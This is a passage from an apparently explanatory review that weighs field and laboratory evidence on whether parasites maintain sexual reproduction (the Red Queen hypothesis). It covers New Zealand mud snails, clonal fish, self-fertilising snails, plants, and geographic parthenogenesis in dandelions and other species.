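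Causation could also run the other way. If sexual snails were inherently easier to infect, populations with many of them would have more infection, whatever had allowed sex to persist there. The lecture notes *Host-parasite coevolution; origin and maintenance of sex* list a 2004 meta-analysis by Dybdahl and colleagues in which clonal snails resisted parasites from other places better than sexual snails did, so this is a real possibility. Surveys of whole populations cannot exclude it, so researchers have to compare sexual and clonal snails that live together and face the same worms.

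The relationship between males and infection is also loose, and Lively calls the results messy. One reason may be that the share of snails carrying worms is a poor measure of the harm worms do. For example, infected snails may die before they can be sampled. They are also more likely to forage after sunrise, which could make them easier to collect by day. King and Lively also point out in *Geographic variation in sterilizing parasite species and the Red Queen* that the worm species that coevolves with the snails may vary between populations.

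Past infection levels could also affect which snails a lake has today. If clones eliminated the sexual snails while worms were rare, a later rise in infection could not bring them back unless sexual snails arrived from elsewhere, because clones do not produce sexual offspring. A heavily infected lake without males is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. A lake with many males and almost no parasites would be stronger evidence against it, but neither survey found one.

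### Shallow and deep water

Comparing snails within a single lake avoids many of the differences between lakes. In Lake Alexandrina, sexual snails and infection are both more common near the shore, while clonal snails are more common in deep water. Lively and colleagues suggested that ducks might help explain this, because ducks feed mainly in water less than three metres deep. A worm in a shallow-water snail has a reasonable chance of being eaten by a duck and producing eggs, but a worm in a deep-water snail will probably leave no descendants. The worms should therefore adapt to the snails near the shore.

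King, Delph and colleagues (2009), in *The geographic mosaic of sex and the Red Queen*, tested this prediction in the laboratory by exposing snails from both depths to the worm's eggs. Worms from Lake Alexandrina infected significantly more of the lake's shallow-water snails than its deep-water ones.

This alone would not show that the worms had adapted to the shallow-water snails. Such snails were easier to infect in two earlier experiments mentioned in *Experimental test for a co-evolutionary hotspot in a host–parasite interaction* (Lively, Delph and colleagues, 2008), and they might simply have weaker defences. But King and colleagues also exposed snails from another lake, Kanieri, to the Alexandrina worms. Lively reports that the worms infected Kanieri's shallow-water snails no more than its deep-water ones. If shallow-water snails had weaker defences in general, those from Kanieri should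 have been easier to infect too. *Coevolutionary hotspots and coldspots for host sex and parasite local adaptation*, a follow-up paper by King, Delph and colleagues, describes worms in two lakes as adapted to the shallow-water snails but not the deep-water ones.

Earlier work had found similar local adaptation on a larger scale. Lively's *Self- / Non-Self-Recognition and Local Adaptation* describes an experiment, published in 1989, in which worms from each of three lakes infected snails from their own lake best. The distance between the lakes made no difference. This suggests that both the snails' resistance and the worms' ability to infect them have a genetic basis, as the hypothesis requires.

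The depth pattern is stronger evidence than the surveys because it connects sex with coevolving worms, not just with infection. Deep-water snails can catch worms, but those worms rarely pass on their genes, so the worm population has little opportunity to adapt to common deep-water clones. However, temperature, food and predators can also change with depth, and any of these might favour one kind of snail. Researchers could test the role of parasites more directly by moving deep-water clones to the shore and comparing their success with and without worms.

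### The replacement of common clones

If parasites limit the spread of clones, common clones should eventually decline. Jokela, Dybdahl and Lively (2009), in *The maintenance of sex, clonal dynamics, and host-parasite coevolution*, tested this by tracking a mixed population at Lake Alexandrina. Within 7 to 10 years, clones that were rare at the start almost completely replaced the most common ones in two habitats. The sexual snails persisted throughout.

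A change in food or climate could also have replaced one set of clones with another, but the common clones' resistance to parasites changed as well. At first they were more resistant than other snails, which may be why they had become common. During the study they became more susceptible to worms from their own lake, but not to worms from elsewhere. If the clones had become weaker in general, for example by accumulating harmful mutations, foreign worms should have infected them more easily too. Most likely, the local worms had adapted to them. Koskella and Lively's laboratory experiment supports this explanation, because the most common clone declined only when worms were present.

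This is good evidence that parasites select against common clones, but weaker evidence that they protect sex, because much of the benefit went to rare clones.

In *Parasites, sex, and clonal diversity in natural snail populations*, King, Jokela and Lively (2011) found that infection in stream populations was more common where more of the snails were sexual and where the clones were more diverse. Parasites may therefore maintain either kind of variety. King and colleagues also considered a simpler possible explanation for the clonal diversity. Sexual snails give rise to new clones, so a population with more sexual snails might have more kinds of clone even if parasites had no effect.

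### Good and bad years for sex

Parasites can maintain sex only if they harm the clones as a group more than the sexual snails. Vergara and colleagues (2014), in *Infection dynamics in coexisting sexual and asexual host populations*, compared infection in the two groups at four sites in Lake Alexandrina over five years. The sexual snails were less infected at most sites and in most years. At times the uninfected share of females was more than twice as high among sexual snails as among clones, enough to offset a twofold cost of sex.

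The clonal snails in this lake were, as a group, more infected than the sexual snails. It is therefore unlikely that the surveys found more males in heavily infected populations merely because sexual snails are easier to infect. The result also partly answers the objection about diverse clones, since the lake contains many clones.

An advantage that appears only at times may still be too small overall. Suppose that 80% of sexual females escape infection every year, that one generation takes a year, and that clones have a twofold advantage. If 60% of clonal females escape infection in each of two years, the ratio of clones to sexual snails rises by 50% a year, to 2.25 times its starting value. To reverse this in the third year, worms would have to infect about 82% of clonal females. Infecting 60% would only stop the clones from gaining further.

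Over the five years of the study, the clones had periodic bouts of heavy infection, and the average fitness of sexual and clonal snails did not differ significantly, according to Grantome's summary of the grant that funded the work. Long-term coexistence requires such similar average fitness. The result also fits Jalinsky and colleagues' description of the ratio of sexual to clonal snails as varying widely among lakes but staying stable within each lake.

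But failing to find a significant difference does not show that fitness was equal, especially with only five years of data. If clones kept an average advantage of 10% a year, the ratio of clones to sexual snails would rise by about 60% in five years. Differences between sites and years could easily hide a change of that size, but after 50 years the ratio would be more than 100 times its starting value.

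Lower infection among sexual snails could also come from a steady benefit of diversity, without the cycles that the Red Queen hypothesis describes. If a sexual population contained many more genotypes than the clones did, each worm could infect fewer of its members, and infection could stay lower even if no genotype became more or less common. Parasites would still favour sex in that case. Two findings from Lake Alexandrina support the cycles. The advantage of the sexual snails rose and fell, and common clones became easier for local worms to infect before other clones replaced them.

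### Extra chromosomes and new clones

Clonal snails have three copies of each chromosome and sexual snails have two, so any comparison between them mixes the effects of chromosome number with those of reproductive mode. *Turning the tide on sex and the microbiota in aquatic animals* raises this problem for a comparison of the snails' microbes, and it applies equally to parasites. With a third copy of each gene, a clone might carry a resistance allele that a sexual snail lacks, which could explain why clones resisted foreign parasites better in the 2004 meta-analysis.

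However, extra chromosomes do not easily explain the main results. In Gibson and colleagues' tanks, clonal females left at least as many surviving offspring as sexual females, so a third set of chromosomes did not reduce their overall fitness. If the third set made clones more resistant in general, clones in the lake should have been less infected than sexual snails, but they were usually more infected. Extra chromosomes also do not explain the change in the common clones over time, because a clone has the same number of chromosomes before and after worms adapt to it.

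Jalinsky and colleagues sequenced the genome of a sexual line from Lake Alexandrina that had been inbred for about 20 years. They expected an ordinary diploid but found strong evidence that an ancestor of the species had duplicated its entire genome after its lineage split from those of its two closest sequenced relatives. They identified 57,703 genes, compared with 32,237 in one relative and 30,310 in the other. In 3,040 groups of related genes, the snail had two copies and each relative had one. In most of these pairs, the two copies differed by a similar small amount, as they would if the pairs had all originated at about the same time.

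The snails have since lost some of the duplicates. Most of the genome still appears to have four copies, while other parts have three or two. Calling sexual snails diploid is therefore a simplification, although clones still have an extra set of chromosomes compared with sexual snails.

The duplication might help clones survive, because a working spare copy of a gene can mask a harmful mutation in another copy. Muller's ratchet would then do less damage to clones in this species, and parasites alone would have to offset more of the cost of sex. The duplication might also have made clones more likely to arise. *P. antipodarum* is the only member of its large family known to have evolved clonal reproduction. Jalinsky and colleagues present this link only as a possibility, and they know of no study showing that genome duplication leads to frequent switches to clonal reproduction.

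The species' success abroad shows that clones can thrive where there are no sexual snails. *Invasive freshwater snails are less sensitive to population density than native conspecifics* reports that the snail has invaded every continent except Antarctica, and that all invasive populations descend from a handful of clones. But these populations do not test the Red Queen hypothesis, because they contain no sexual snails for the clones to replace.

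In New Zealand, new clones arise often, which is a more serious problem for the Red Queen hypothesis because the clones together may become almost as varied as the sexual snails and so suffer less from parasites. Researchers could test this by comparing sexual and clonal snails again in lakes with different numbers of clones. If the sexual snails were just as well protected where clones were most diverse, the objection would be much weaker.

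## Parasites in other sexual and clonal relatives

Clonal mud snails in Lake Alexandrina usually carry more worms than the sexual snails beside them. In 1992, the review *Parasites and sex* counted heavier infection in clonal animals as part of the strong evidence for the Red Queen hypothesis. Later studies of fish found clones more infected than their sexual relatives in some places and less infected in others. Many of these clones are hybrids or have extra sets of chromosomes, which can change their resistance regardless of how common the clone is.

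### Topminnows in Mexican pools

The topminnow *Poeciliopsis monacha*, a small sexual fish, shares streams in north-western Mexico with all-female clones. The clones arose from crosses with a related species, *P. lucida*, and have two sets of chromosomes from *P. monacha* and one from *P. lucida*. They reproduce by gynogenesis. A clonal female still has to mate, because sperm trigger her eggs to develop, but the eggs normally discard the male's genes.

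Lively, Craddock and Vrijenhoek (1990), in *Red Queen hypothesis supported by parasitism in sexual and clonal fish*, examined fish from three rock pools for black-spot disease. Trematode larvae cause the disease by burrowing into the body wall, where they form visible cysts. Larger fish had more cysts, so the researchers compared how steeply the number of cysts rose with body length. They expected the number to rise fastest in the most common clone, because they assumed that any single genotype in a varied sexual population is much rarer.

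| Pool and year | Sexual fish examined | Clonal fish examined | Gained cysts fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Pool, 1978 | 23 | 29 of clone I | Clone I |
| Log Pool, 1985 | 91 | 81 of clone I | Clone I |
| Sandal Pool, 1985 | 138 | 44 of clone I, 75 of clone II | Clone II |
| Heart Pool, 1983 | 27 | 34 of clone I | Sexual fish |
| Heart Pool, 1985 | 171 | 48 of clone I | Clone I |

In Sandal Pool, where clone I was the rarer clone, it was no more infected than the sexual fish. Its heavier infection in Log Pool therefore probably did not come from a general weakness. Clone II was not the rarer clone in any of the pools, so a general weakness cannot be ruled out for it.

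A drought dried out Heart Pool in 1976. A few fish had recolonised it by 1978, and their sexual descendants were highly inbred. In 1983 the sexual fish had more cysts for their length than the clone, even though the clone was more common. Vrijenhoek's group then added genetically varied sexual females from a nearby population, and two years later the sexual fish had fewer cysts for their length than the clone.

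The reversal fits the Red Queen hypothesis, because sex produces few new genotypes when the parents are genetically almost identical. However, inbreeding can also weaken animals generally, and other traits linked to fitness had declined in this pool. The new females could have both restored genetic variation and reduced the harm from inbreeding. Only one pool had this history, so some other change between 1983 and 1985 may also have contributed.

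Infection also varied more among sexual fish than among clonal fish. After allowing for length, the variance among sexual fish was at least twice that of the clone in both Log Pool samples and in Heart Pool in 1985. The inbred sexual fish of 1983 varied no more than the clone. This pattern would be expected if genes affect susceptibility, though it did not appear in Sandal Pool, where infection was light.

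In *A Reevaluation of the Red-Queen Model for the Maintenance of Sex*, Weeks (1996) used life-history data from clonal and sexual *Poeciliopsis* to reassess the hypothesis's assumptions. In *Gynogenetic Fish* (2024), Lively reports that Weeks used different samples and did not find some of the original significant effects, which Lively attributes to small samples. If 60% of clonal fish and 40% of sexual fish carried a parasite, a study of 100 fish of each kind would have about an 81% chance of finding a significant difference, compared with about 24% for a study of 20 of each. Weeks's result is therefore weak evidence that the effects are absent. But some of the original samples were also small, and significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate effects.

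Lively and his colleagues did not claim that the trematode maintains sex in these fish. The clones need sperm from sexual males, so they cannot replace the sexual population without dying out themselves. Sexual fish may also use a wider range of resources. Weeks (1995), in *Comparisons of life-history traits between clonal and sexual fish*, tested this by raising the two forms apart and together. Results from fish raised apart suggested that the sexual form used a wider range of resources. When the two forms were raised together, however, the clones grew faster and became more fecund, while the sexual fish lost about as much as the clones gained.

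### Carp and mollies

The gibel carp, *Carassius gibelio*, has invaded much of Europe. Some populations contain sexual males and females with two sets of chromosomes alongside clonal females with three, which also need sperm to reproduce. For *A Long Temporal Study of Parasitism in Asexual-Sexual Populations of Carassius gibelio* (2018), Pakosta, Vetešník and Šimková caught 203 carp in a Czech river over four Augusts, from 2012 to 2015, and counted their parasites.

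Sexual fish carried significantly more parasites in total than clonal fish in 2012 and 2015, but the difference was not significant in the other two years. The average sexual female had 105 *Gyrodactylus sprostonae*, a flatworm that lives on the gills and fins, while the average clonal female had 19. A few very heavily infected fish, including one with 1,387, raised the average for sexual females. The exception was nematodes, which were more numerous in clonal fish. Pakosta and colleagues attribute this to the clones' larger bodies.

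The clones made up only 30% to 40% of this population. In an earlier study at another site, where clones made up just over half, they were slightly more infected than the sexual fish. The Czech clones also varied genetically. Pakosta and colleagues found five variants of mitochondrial DNA among the clonal gibel carp and three among the sexual ones. Mee and Rowe (2006) point out that parasites give sexual hosts less of an advantage when the clones vary.

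Among the clones, fish with the most common mitochondrial variant were no more infected than fish with most of the other variants. Fish with one uncommon variant had fewer parasites, but there were only 11 of them, eight caught in 2012. Mitochondrial DNA is a poor guide to resistance, however, because clones with the same variant may have different immune genes. The earlier study, which compared immune genes directly, found more parasites in fish with the most common clonal genotype than in sexual fish or fish with rare clonal genotypes.

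These differences might explain why the two studies disagree, but the later result still does not support the hypothesis. Pakosta and colleagues conclude that Red Queen dynamics did not drive infection in this population over the four years.

Results from other fish are equally mixed. Pakosta and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Hakoyama and others of a related carp complex, in which clonal females were more infected with a trematode than their sexual relatives. The clonal form was uncommon there, and the researchers attributed part of the difference to its weaker general immune response. Parasite adaptation to a common host is therefore not the only plausible cause.

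The Amazon molly is a clonal fish that arose from a cross between two sexual species. In 2005, Tobler and Schlupp compared its parasites with those of one parent species in four populations. They found no difference in two populations, more parasites in the clones in the third, and more microscopic parasites in the sexual fish in the fourth. *Sex and parasitism*, a conference abstract that includes samples from 2011, found that sexual mollies generally had more parasites than Amazon mollies. A low count is not always a sign of resistance, though. Fish of both species had fewer parasites in winter than in summer, which, according to the abstract, suggests that heavily infected fish had died.

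### Hybrid clones and extra chromosomes

A hybrid clone carries genes from two species. It may inherit a defence that its sexual neighbour lacks, or the two sets of genes may work badly together and weaken the clone. Parasites adapted to the sexual species may also be less able to infect a hybrid. As with the mud snails, extra sets of chromosomes can change resistance, and they may also alter growth and body size. None of these effects depends on how common the clone is.

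Inherited differences in resistance can mask selection against common genotypes or produce the same pattern without it. Suppose that 30% of sexual fish are infected, and that a hybrid clone inherits a defence that halves its infection rate to 15%. If parasites then adapt to the clone as it becomes common and double its infection rate, the rate returns to 30%. A survey would find no difference between clonal and sexual fish, even though parasites had adapted to the common clone as the Red Queen hypothesis predicts. If the clone had instead inherited a weakness that doubled its infection rate, 60% of its members would be infected even if no parasite had adapted to it.

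A single comparison can still show which form carries more parasites at that time. If researchers also measure the damage those parasites do, they can tell whether infection currently favours the sexual form. To show that being common caused the difference, they need to compare clones with the same origin and number of chromosome sets, like the two in Sandal Pool. Stronger evidence would come from following one clone as it became common, or from testing it against both local and foreign parasites, as researchers did with the mud snails.

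### Repeated genotypes in a Kenyan stream

Studying self-fertilising species avoids this problem, because repeated selfing produces nearly uniform lines without hybridisation or extra chromosomes. The African freshwater snail *Biomphalaria pfeifferi* usually fertilises itself. It is the most important snail host of *Schistosoma mansoni*, a trematode that causes intestinal schistosomiasis in people.

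For *Evidence for persistent multilocus genotypes of Biomphalaria pfeifferi in a natural population*, Oduor, Kariuki and colleagues (2025) collected 502 snails from one site on a Kenyan stream in six visits over ten months. They assigned snails the same genotype if the snails matched at all 14 genetic markers. Of the 319 genotypes, 26 appeared on at least two visits, and 124 snails carried one of those 26.

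*S. mansoni* infected 65 of these 124 snails (52.4%), compared with 73 of the other 378 (19.3%). Trematodes of any kind infected 83.1% and 29.1%, respectively. Of the 17 snails with the most common genotype, 16 were infected. The less infected group included both unique genotypes and genotypes that several snails shared on a single visit. Some of the repeated genotypes were not common, occurring in only two snails.

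The month of collection accounts for part of the gap. About three quarters of the snails carried trematodes in March, when the team collected over a third of the snails with repeated genotypes. If infection had depended only on the month, then based on the monthly totals, *S. mansoni* would have infected about 33% of the snails with repeated genotypes and 26% of the rest, a much smaller gap than the actual one.

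Oduor and colleagues offer several explanations. Parasites may have adapted to the persistent genotypes, or those genotypes may have had weaker resistance from the start. Snails of some genotypes may also live longer, which gives them more time to catch parasites, or they may survive longer once infected. If infected snails of one genotype live twice as long as those of another, about twice as many will be infected at any time, even if both catch parasites at the same low rate.

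Tracking infection in each genotype as the genotype became common could help separate these explanations, but ten months may be too short. Floods may also remove established genotypes before parasites can adapt to them. The study did not compare selfed with outcrossed offspring, so it would not show that outcrossing protects snails even if parasites had adapted to common genotypes.

### Seeds and clonal shoots

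Many plants produce both seeds and clonal shoots, so researchers can compare the two kinds of offspring within one species. In 1988 Kelley, Antonovics and Schmitt published a test of whether sex gives a short-term advantage in sweet vernal grass, *Anthoxanthum odoratum*. Burt (1990), in *The evolutionary biology of sex and recombination*, cites the study as having found one.

Viruses could explain the seedlings' advantage if they spread less easily among varied seedlings than among identical shoots. But seedlings could also do better because sex had removed harmful mutations. Kelley later planned to measure the effects of viral disease and mutational damage in the field, using a plant that reproduces both sexually and clonally. Protecting some plants from viruses would help separate the explanations. If viruses caused the whole advantage, it should disappear among the protected plants, but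 an advantage from removing mutations should remain.

Burt compared leaf damage on American beech seedlings with damage on suckers, the clonal shoots that grow from a tree's roots. Seedlings had less damage, but the difference shrank with height, which Burt used as a sign of age. One would expect this if local parasites were already adapted to the parent tree and gradually adapted to the seedlings too. But suckers also draw on an established root system, which could affect their leaves in ways that fade with age.

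Other results gave less support for the idea that sex defends against parasites. Outcrossed crops lost at least as much to pests and disease as inbred ones. Planting more varied jewelweed, *Impatiens capensis*, in the same pot did not reduce pests or increase total growth. Burt concluded that sex is more likely to help by making offspring different from their parents than by making them different from one another.

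### Comparisons across species

Recombination should be more frequent in long-lived hosts if parasites favour it. A parasite with a 30-day generation goes through three generations before a mammal that matures at 90 days can breed, but about 120 before one that matures at ten years can. Burt and Bell tested this prediction in 1987.

Burt and Bell used published counts of crossovers, the points where paired chromosomes exchange segments, in males of 24 non-domesticated mammal species. Each chromosome pair usually needs one crossover to separate properly, so they considered only those beyond the first. Species that matured later had more of these extra crossovers (correlation 0.875), with about 11 more for each tenfold increase in age at maturity. The correlation was still 0.689 after they allowed for body weight.

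The tangled bank explanation predicts more recombination in species with large litters, whose young compete with one another. Burt and Bell found no such pattern. Critics replied that the parasites of long-lived mammals might have proportionately longer generations, which would remove the parasites' evolutionary advantage. Burt and Bell then gathered data on 37 parasites and found that parasite generations lengthened with host generations, but much less than proportionately.

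The correlation still does not show that parasites caused the extra recombination. Seven domesticated species averaged 16 more additional crossovers than expected from their age at maturity, which Burt and Bell attribute to breeders selecting new combinations of traits. Selection unrelated to parasites can therefore raise recombination substantially. Long-lived mammals also tend to have smaller populations, in which Hill–Robertson interference could favour recombination. Because all these mammals reproduce sexually, the comparison cannot show whether parasites offset the cost of males.

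Another critic objected that related species are not independent evidence. If ten species inherited both late maturity and frequent crossovers from one ancestor, they might reflect only one evolutionary change. Burt and Bell repeated the analysis using averages for each family of mammals and found almost the same correlation, 0.883. Burt later recommended a more direct method, which tests whether changes in one trait accompany changes in the other across the evolutionary tree.

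In 2015 Gibson and Fuentes published a test of whether parasitic nematodes outcross more than free-living ones, accounting for how the species are related. The Red Queen hypothesis predicts that they do, because the parasites' hosts keep evolving new defences. But free-living worms may self-fertilise for another reason. A worm that reaches a new patch of food alone can found a population only if it does not need a mate.

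## Clonal forms in marginal habitats

Clonal animals and plants often live in different places from their closest sexual relatives. The French zoologist Albert Vandel named this pattern geographic parthenogenesis in 1928, after noticing that clonal arthropods in Europe tended to have wider and more northerly ranges than sexual ones. The northward trend did not hold in every species, so he used the term for any species whose sexual and parthenogenetic forms occupy distinct areas, even if those areas partly overlap. Later work, beginning with a 1978 paper by Glesener and Tilman, suggests that clones are also more common at high altitudes, on islands, in dry places and on disturbed or recently glaciated ground.

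If parasites help maintain sex, clones may do well in marginal habitats because parasites are scarce there. But clones may also do well there because mates can be hard to find, or because many of these habitats have been habitable only since the last ice age.

### The pattern and its exceptions

*Explaining the geographic distributions of sexual and asexual populations* cites a count by Bierzychudek of 43 cases in which botanists knew the ranges of both a clonal plant and a close sexual relative. The clonal plant had the more northerly range in 76% of them. But the cases came from only ten genera, and related species may share a history that shaped their ranges, so this is weaker evidence than 43 independent cases.

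The daisy *Townsendia hookeri* grows in western North America, where glaciers once covered the middle of its range. *Geographical Parthenogenesis in Alpine and Arctic Plants* (Hörandl, 2023) describes sexual plants to the north and south, in areas that stayed free of ice, and only clonal plants in between. If clones simply did better further north, they should have taken over the northern refuge too. In the alpine hawkweed *Hieracium alpinum*, sexual plants live in the Carpathians, and only clonal plants have colonised the once-glaciated parts of the Alps and Scandinavia.

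The Australian gecko *Heteronotia binoei* is a case that ice does not explain. It has both sexual and clonal forms, and the clones live where rainfall is persistently low. Kearney and colleagues, who compared the geckos' distribution with climate, cite genetic evidence that the clones arose in small areas near the western limit of their present range, so the clones must have spread east.

The altitude trend is particularly unreliable. Hörandl cites a study of 229 members of the daisy family in the Alps that found no link between clonal reproduction and altitude. In Switzerland, sexual dandelions grow higher up than clonal ones. The latitude trend also has exceptions. *Genetic Differentiation of Bisexual and Parthenogenetic Populations of Plant Louse Cacopsylla ledi* reports apparently sexual populations in the Russian High North. *Diversity in the Reproductive Modes of European Daphnia pulicaria*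 reports that populations of this water flea in the High Tatra mountains fit the pattern but those in the Pyrenees do not.

Lists of examples may also make the pattern look more general than it is, because biologists more easily notice species whose two forms live apart than species whose forms are mixed. *Extremely Widespread Parthenogenesis and a Trade-Off Between Alternative Forms of Reproduction* identifies at least 18 mayfly species with both sexual and parthenogenetic populations, only two of which show geographic parthenogenesis. In some other groups, the two forms live in a patchwork that follows no clear environmental gradient. *Does ecology shape geographical parthenogenesis* cites a 2016 review of such cases by Tilquin and Kokko, and states that the pattern has no accepted general explanation. Cold and past glaciation cannot easily explain a patchwork, but parasites might, because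 infection can differ greatly between neighbouring populations.

### Why fewer parasites would favour clones

Glesener and Tilman saw the geography as evidence that interactions with predators and competitors, as well as parasites, maintain sex. In his 1982 book, Bell compared the distributions of many sexual and clonal animals and plants. Lively reports that the data led Bell to reject the lottery model, which predicts the most sex in unstable places. The tangled bank model is harder to reject on these grounds because harsh places may also be less crowded.

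The parasite explanation follows from the break-even condition. Suppose that parasites sterilise every female they infect, and that clones otherwise multiply twice as fast as sexual females. In a southern habitat, parasites infect 70% of clonal females and 20% of sexual ones. Clones then multiply at 30% of their parasite-free rate, and sexual females at 40% of that same rate (80% of half), so the sexual females multiply faster. If infection is only half as common further north, the figures become 65% for clones and 45% for sexual females, and the clones multiply 44% faster. Clones can therefore take over at the margin even if some parasites remain, as long as they are scarce enough. This could happen if hosts are too sparse to infect one another often or if settlers left their parasites behind.

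This explanation requires both that marginal habitats have less parasite pressure and that this difference determines whether sexual or clonal forms prevail. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, because a habitat with few parasites may favour clones for some other reason.

### Dandelions and their enemies

The common dandelion provides a test of the first claim. Its sexual form has two sets of chromosomes and cannot fertilise itself, while its clonal form has three sets and makes seeds without fertilisation. Both grow in south-central Europe, but only clones reach Scandinavia. In *Geographic parthenogenesis and plant-enemy interactions in the common dandelion*, Verhoeven and Biere (2013) sampled 18 populations from France to southern Sweden. All eight northern populations were entirely clonal. Of the ten southern populations, five were entirely sexual, three mixed and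 two entirely clonal.

The researchers checked plants for rust fungus and, in 12 of the populations, opened flower heads to look for the larvae of a seed-eating weevil. They also collected soil from four northern and four southern sites. They grew seedlings from all eight sites in a greenhouse, in sterilised sand with microbes added from each soil, and compared their growth with that of seedlings in sterile sand alone. Because every seedling grew in the same greenhouse, differences in climate could not affect the comparison.

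| Enemy | South | North | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weevil larvae | In 37% of flower heads | In 13% | 0.045 |
| Rust fungus | On 26% of plants | On 7% | 0.12 |
| Soil microbes | Growth 1% to 14% lower | From 9% lower to 6% higher | 0.051 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if north and south did not really differ, and biologists usually require it to be below 0.05. Only the weevil result meets that standard. Verhoeven and Biere give some weight to all three differences being in the same direction, while Hörandl's review counts only the weevil as differing between the regions. Populations also varied greatly within each region. Rust was absent from six of the northern populations but infected 49% of the plants in another. One entirely clonal southern population had rust on 40% of its plants, and two entirely sexual ones had none.

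Weevils showed the clearest difference between south and north, but they are a weak candidate for maintaining sex. They eat up to 30% of the seeds in an infested flower head, so they would destroy at most about 11% of all seeds in the south, compared with 4% in the north. Even if they attacked only clones, an 11% loss would offset only a 12% reproductive advantage. Nobody knows whether some dandelion genotypes resist the weevil better than others, as the Red Queen hypothesis requires. Rust fungi do infect dandelions according to genotype, but the difference between south and north was less certain for rust than for the other two enemies.

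The soil experiment also tested for local adaptation. If soil microbes had adapted to the local dandelions, seedlings should have grown worse in soil from their own site, but Verhoeven and Biere found no such effect. The seedlings were only a few weeks old and came from varied populations, so the experiment could have missed adaptation to one common clone.

Biologists disagree about whether plants in the north have fewer enemies. Verhoeven and Biere cite two large 2011 studies by Moles and colleagues that found no overall trend with latitude in plant-eating or plant defences. Verhoeven and Biere argue that these studies mixed very different species, and that comparing populations of one species is a better test. Hörandl adds that surveys of defensive chemicals suggest that high-latitude plants are more resistant than tropical ones. There is less evidence about disease, and many studies of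 it cover only a small range of latitudes.

### Does infection predict where clones live?

Testing the second claim requires places that differ in infection but are otherwise similar. The southern dandelion populations come closer to this than the full transect. Among them, rust and weevils both tended to be less common where more plants were clonal, but neither trend was significant. Clonal dandelions can also be genetically diverse, which would reduce their disadvantage against parasites.

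In Lively's surveys of New Zealand mud snails, infection predicted the share of males better than habitat did. Infection had a correlation of 0.36 with the share of males after he controlled for habitat, compared with 0.21 for habitat after he controlled for infection. A shortage of mates did not explain the link between infection and males in his 1992 survey, although infection was slightly more common in denser populations.

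Lively and Jokela resampled 20 of the lakes 10 to 15 years after the first visits. Lakes that had been heavily infected usually still were, and those with many males usually still had many. When they averaged the two samples from each lake, the frequency of males had a correlation of 0.47 with infection, so infection accounted statistically for about 22% of the variation in male frequency. The resampling makes it unlikely that the original link came from sampling lakes in unusual years, but any lasting difference between lakes, such as depth or food supply, could contribute to it.

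Results from other species are mixed. Verhoeven and Biere cite a survey of psychid moths that found more sex where parasites were more common, as the hypothesis predicts. Surveys of bark beetles, the water flea *Daphnia pulex* and another freshwater snail found no such pattern. In the alpine hawkweed, seed-eating insects attacked sexual and clonal plants about equally, and damage did not change with latitude. Sexual and clonal forms of the desert shrub *Parthenium argentatum* tolerated a disease-causing fungus equally well.

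Hörandl concludes from such work that the Red Queen hypothesis has no support as an explanation of geographic parthenogenesis in plants. The few available studies are consistent with her conclusion, but they are not strong tests. For example, a plant's general tolerance of a fungus is little evidence of whether fungi adapt to common clones. Her stronger objection is that many supposedly clonal plants sometimes reproduce sexually and have many genotypes. If the northern populations are nearly as varied as the southern ones, there is less reason to think they need to escape parasites.

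### Lone founders and the retreat of the ice

A single clonal female can start a new population. Suppose patches of newly exposed ground receive an average of 0.1 seeds each, landing at random. About 9.5% of patches receive at least one seed, which is enough for a clone, but only 0.47% receive the two or more that a self-sterile sexual plant needs. Clones can therefore colonise about 20 times as many patches as such sexual plants can. With an average of three seeds per patch, they could colonise only 1.2 times as many. At the edge of a range, this advantage could be far larger than the twofold cost of sex, and it does not depend on parasites.

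Some clonal plants need pollen to form the food store in their seeds, while others need none. If the ability to reproduce alone matters, the plants that need no pollen should spread further. Hörandl found that they do tend to have larger and more polar ranges, a pattern that parasites would not obviously cause. However, clonal plants that need no pollen are concentrated in the daisy family, so the result may partly reflect other features of that family.

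In the North American genus *Boechera*, many sexual plants fertilise themselves, so they, like clones, can found a population alone. Sexual and clonal forms are geographically separated in only a few species. This fits the founder explanation, but the clones in this genus often lack extra chromosomes, which could also explain why separation is rare.

Faster colonisation may not fully explain the distribution of clones, even where glaciers have retreated. In one simulation of the alpine buttercup *Ranunculus kuepferi*, clones recolonised the Alps more efficiently than sexual plants, despite producing fewer seeds. Another study of the species, however, found that clones crossed a barrier in the south-western Alps mostly by shifting to colder conditions, not by spreading faster. In about 24% of the plant cases Hörandl reviewed, clones were the only form on once-glaciated ground.

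The mud snail's invasive clones, which *Invasive freshwater snails form novel microbial relationships* describes as rarely infected, fit both the parasite and founder explanations.

### Hardy clones and extra chromosomes

Clones may also suit marginal habitats because of their particular genotypes. One hypothesis is that selection favours a "general-purpose" genotype that tolerates a wide range of conditions, which predicts a few widespread clones at the margin. Another, called frozen niche variation, is that each clone preserves a genotype suited to a narrow niche and many clones together cover a wide area, which predicts different clones in different habitats.

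Robinson, Weeks and Hoffmann (2002), in *Geographic Patterns of Clonal Diversity in the Earth Mite Species Penthaleus major*, found fewer kinds of clone towards the edge of the mite's range, but no single group predominated there, which counts against a general-purpose genotype. North American hawthorns do have widespread generalist clones, so species may differ in this respect.

Many clones also have extra sets of chromosomes or began as hybrids, either of which could make them hardier. *Ameletus Mayflies* cites a weevil study that compared sexual forms with clones with two, three or four sets of chromosomes and attributed the clones' success to the extra sets. However, clonal *Daphnia pulicaria* in the High Tatra show no sign of extra sets. Verhoeven and Biere describe a rock cress in which clones with two sets have spread further into once-glaciated areas than clones with more. Extra sets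 may help some clones, but the pattern can occur without them.

Sexual residents at the margin are also at a disadvantage if they mate with immigrants, because their offspring inherit genes suited to other habitats. A clone keeps its locally successful genotype however many immigrants arrive. *Explaining the geographic distributions of sexual and asexual populations* presents computer simulations suggesting that the movement of individuals could account for much of the pattern.

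Food supply may matter too. *Parthenogenetic vs. sexual reproduction in oribatid mite communities* contrasts the Red Queen hypothesis with the structured resource theory. This theory, a relative of the tangled bank, predicts sex where resources are scarce and clumped. If harsh conditions keep killing animals before they use up their food, varied offspring gain less from dividing it.

Field experiments could separate several of these explanations. Researchers could sow sexual and clonal dandelions together in the north and the south, densely enough for the sexual plants to find mates, and protect half the plots from parasites. If parasites determine where each form lives, clones should outcompete sexual plants in the north and in the protected southern plots, but not in the unprotected southern ones. If clones dominate the north only because they arrived first, sexual plants should survive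 there once sown. If clones tolerate cold better, they should outcompete sexual plants in the north, but protection should make little difference in the south. The experiment would have to run for many generations, because parasites need time to adapt to a clone after it becomes common.

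## Laboratory tests of coevolution and sex

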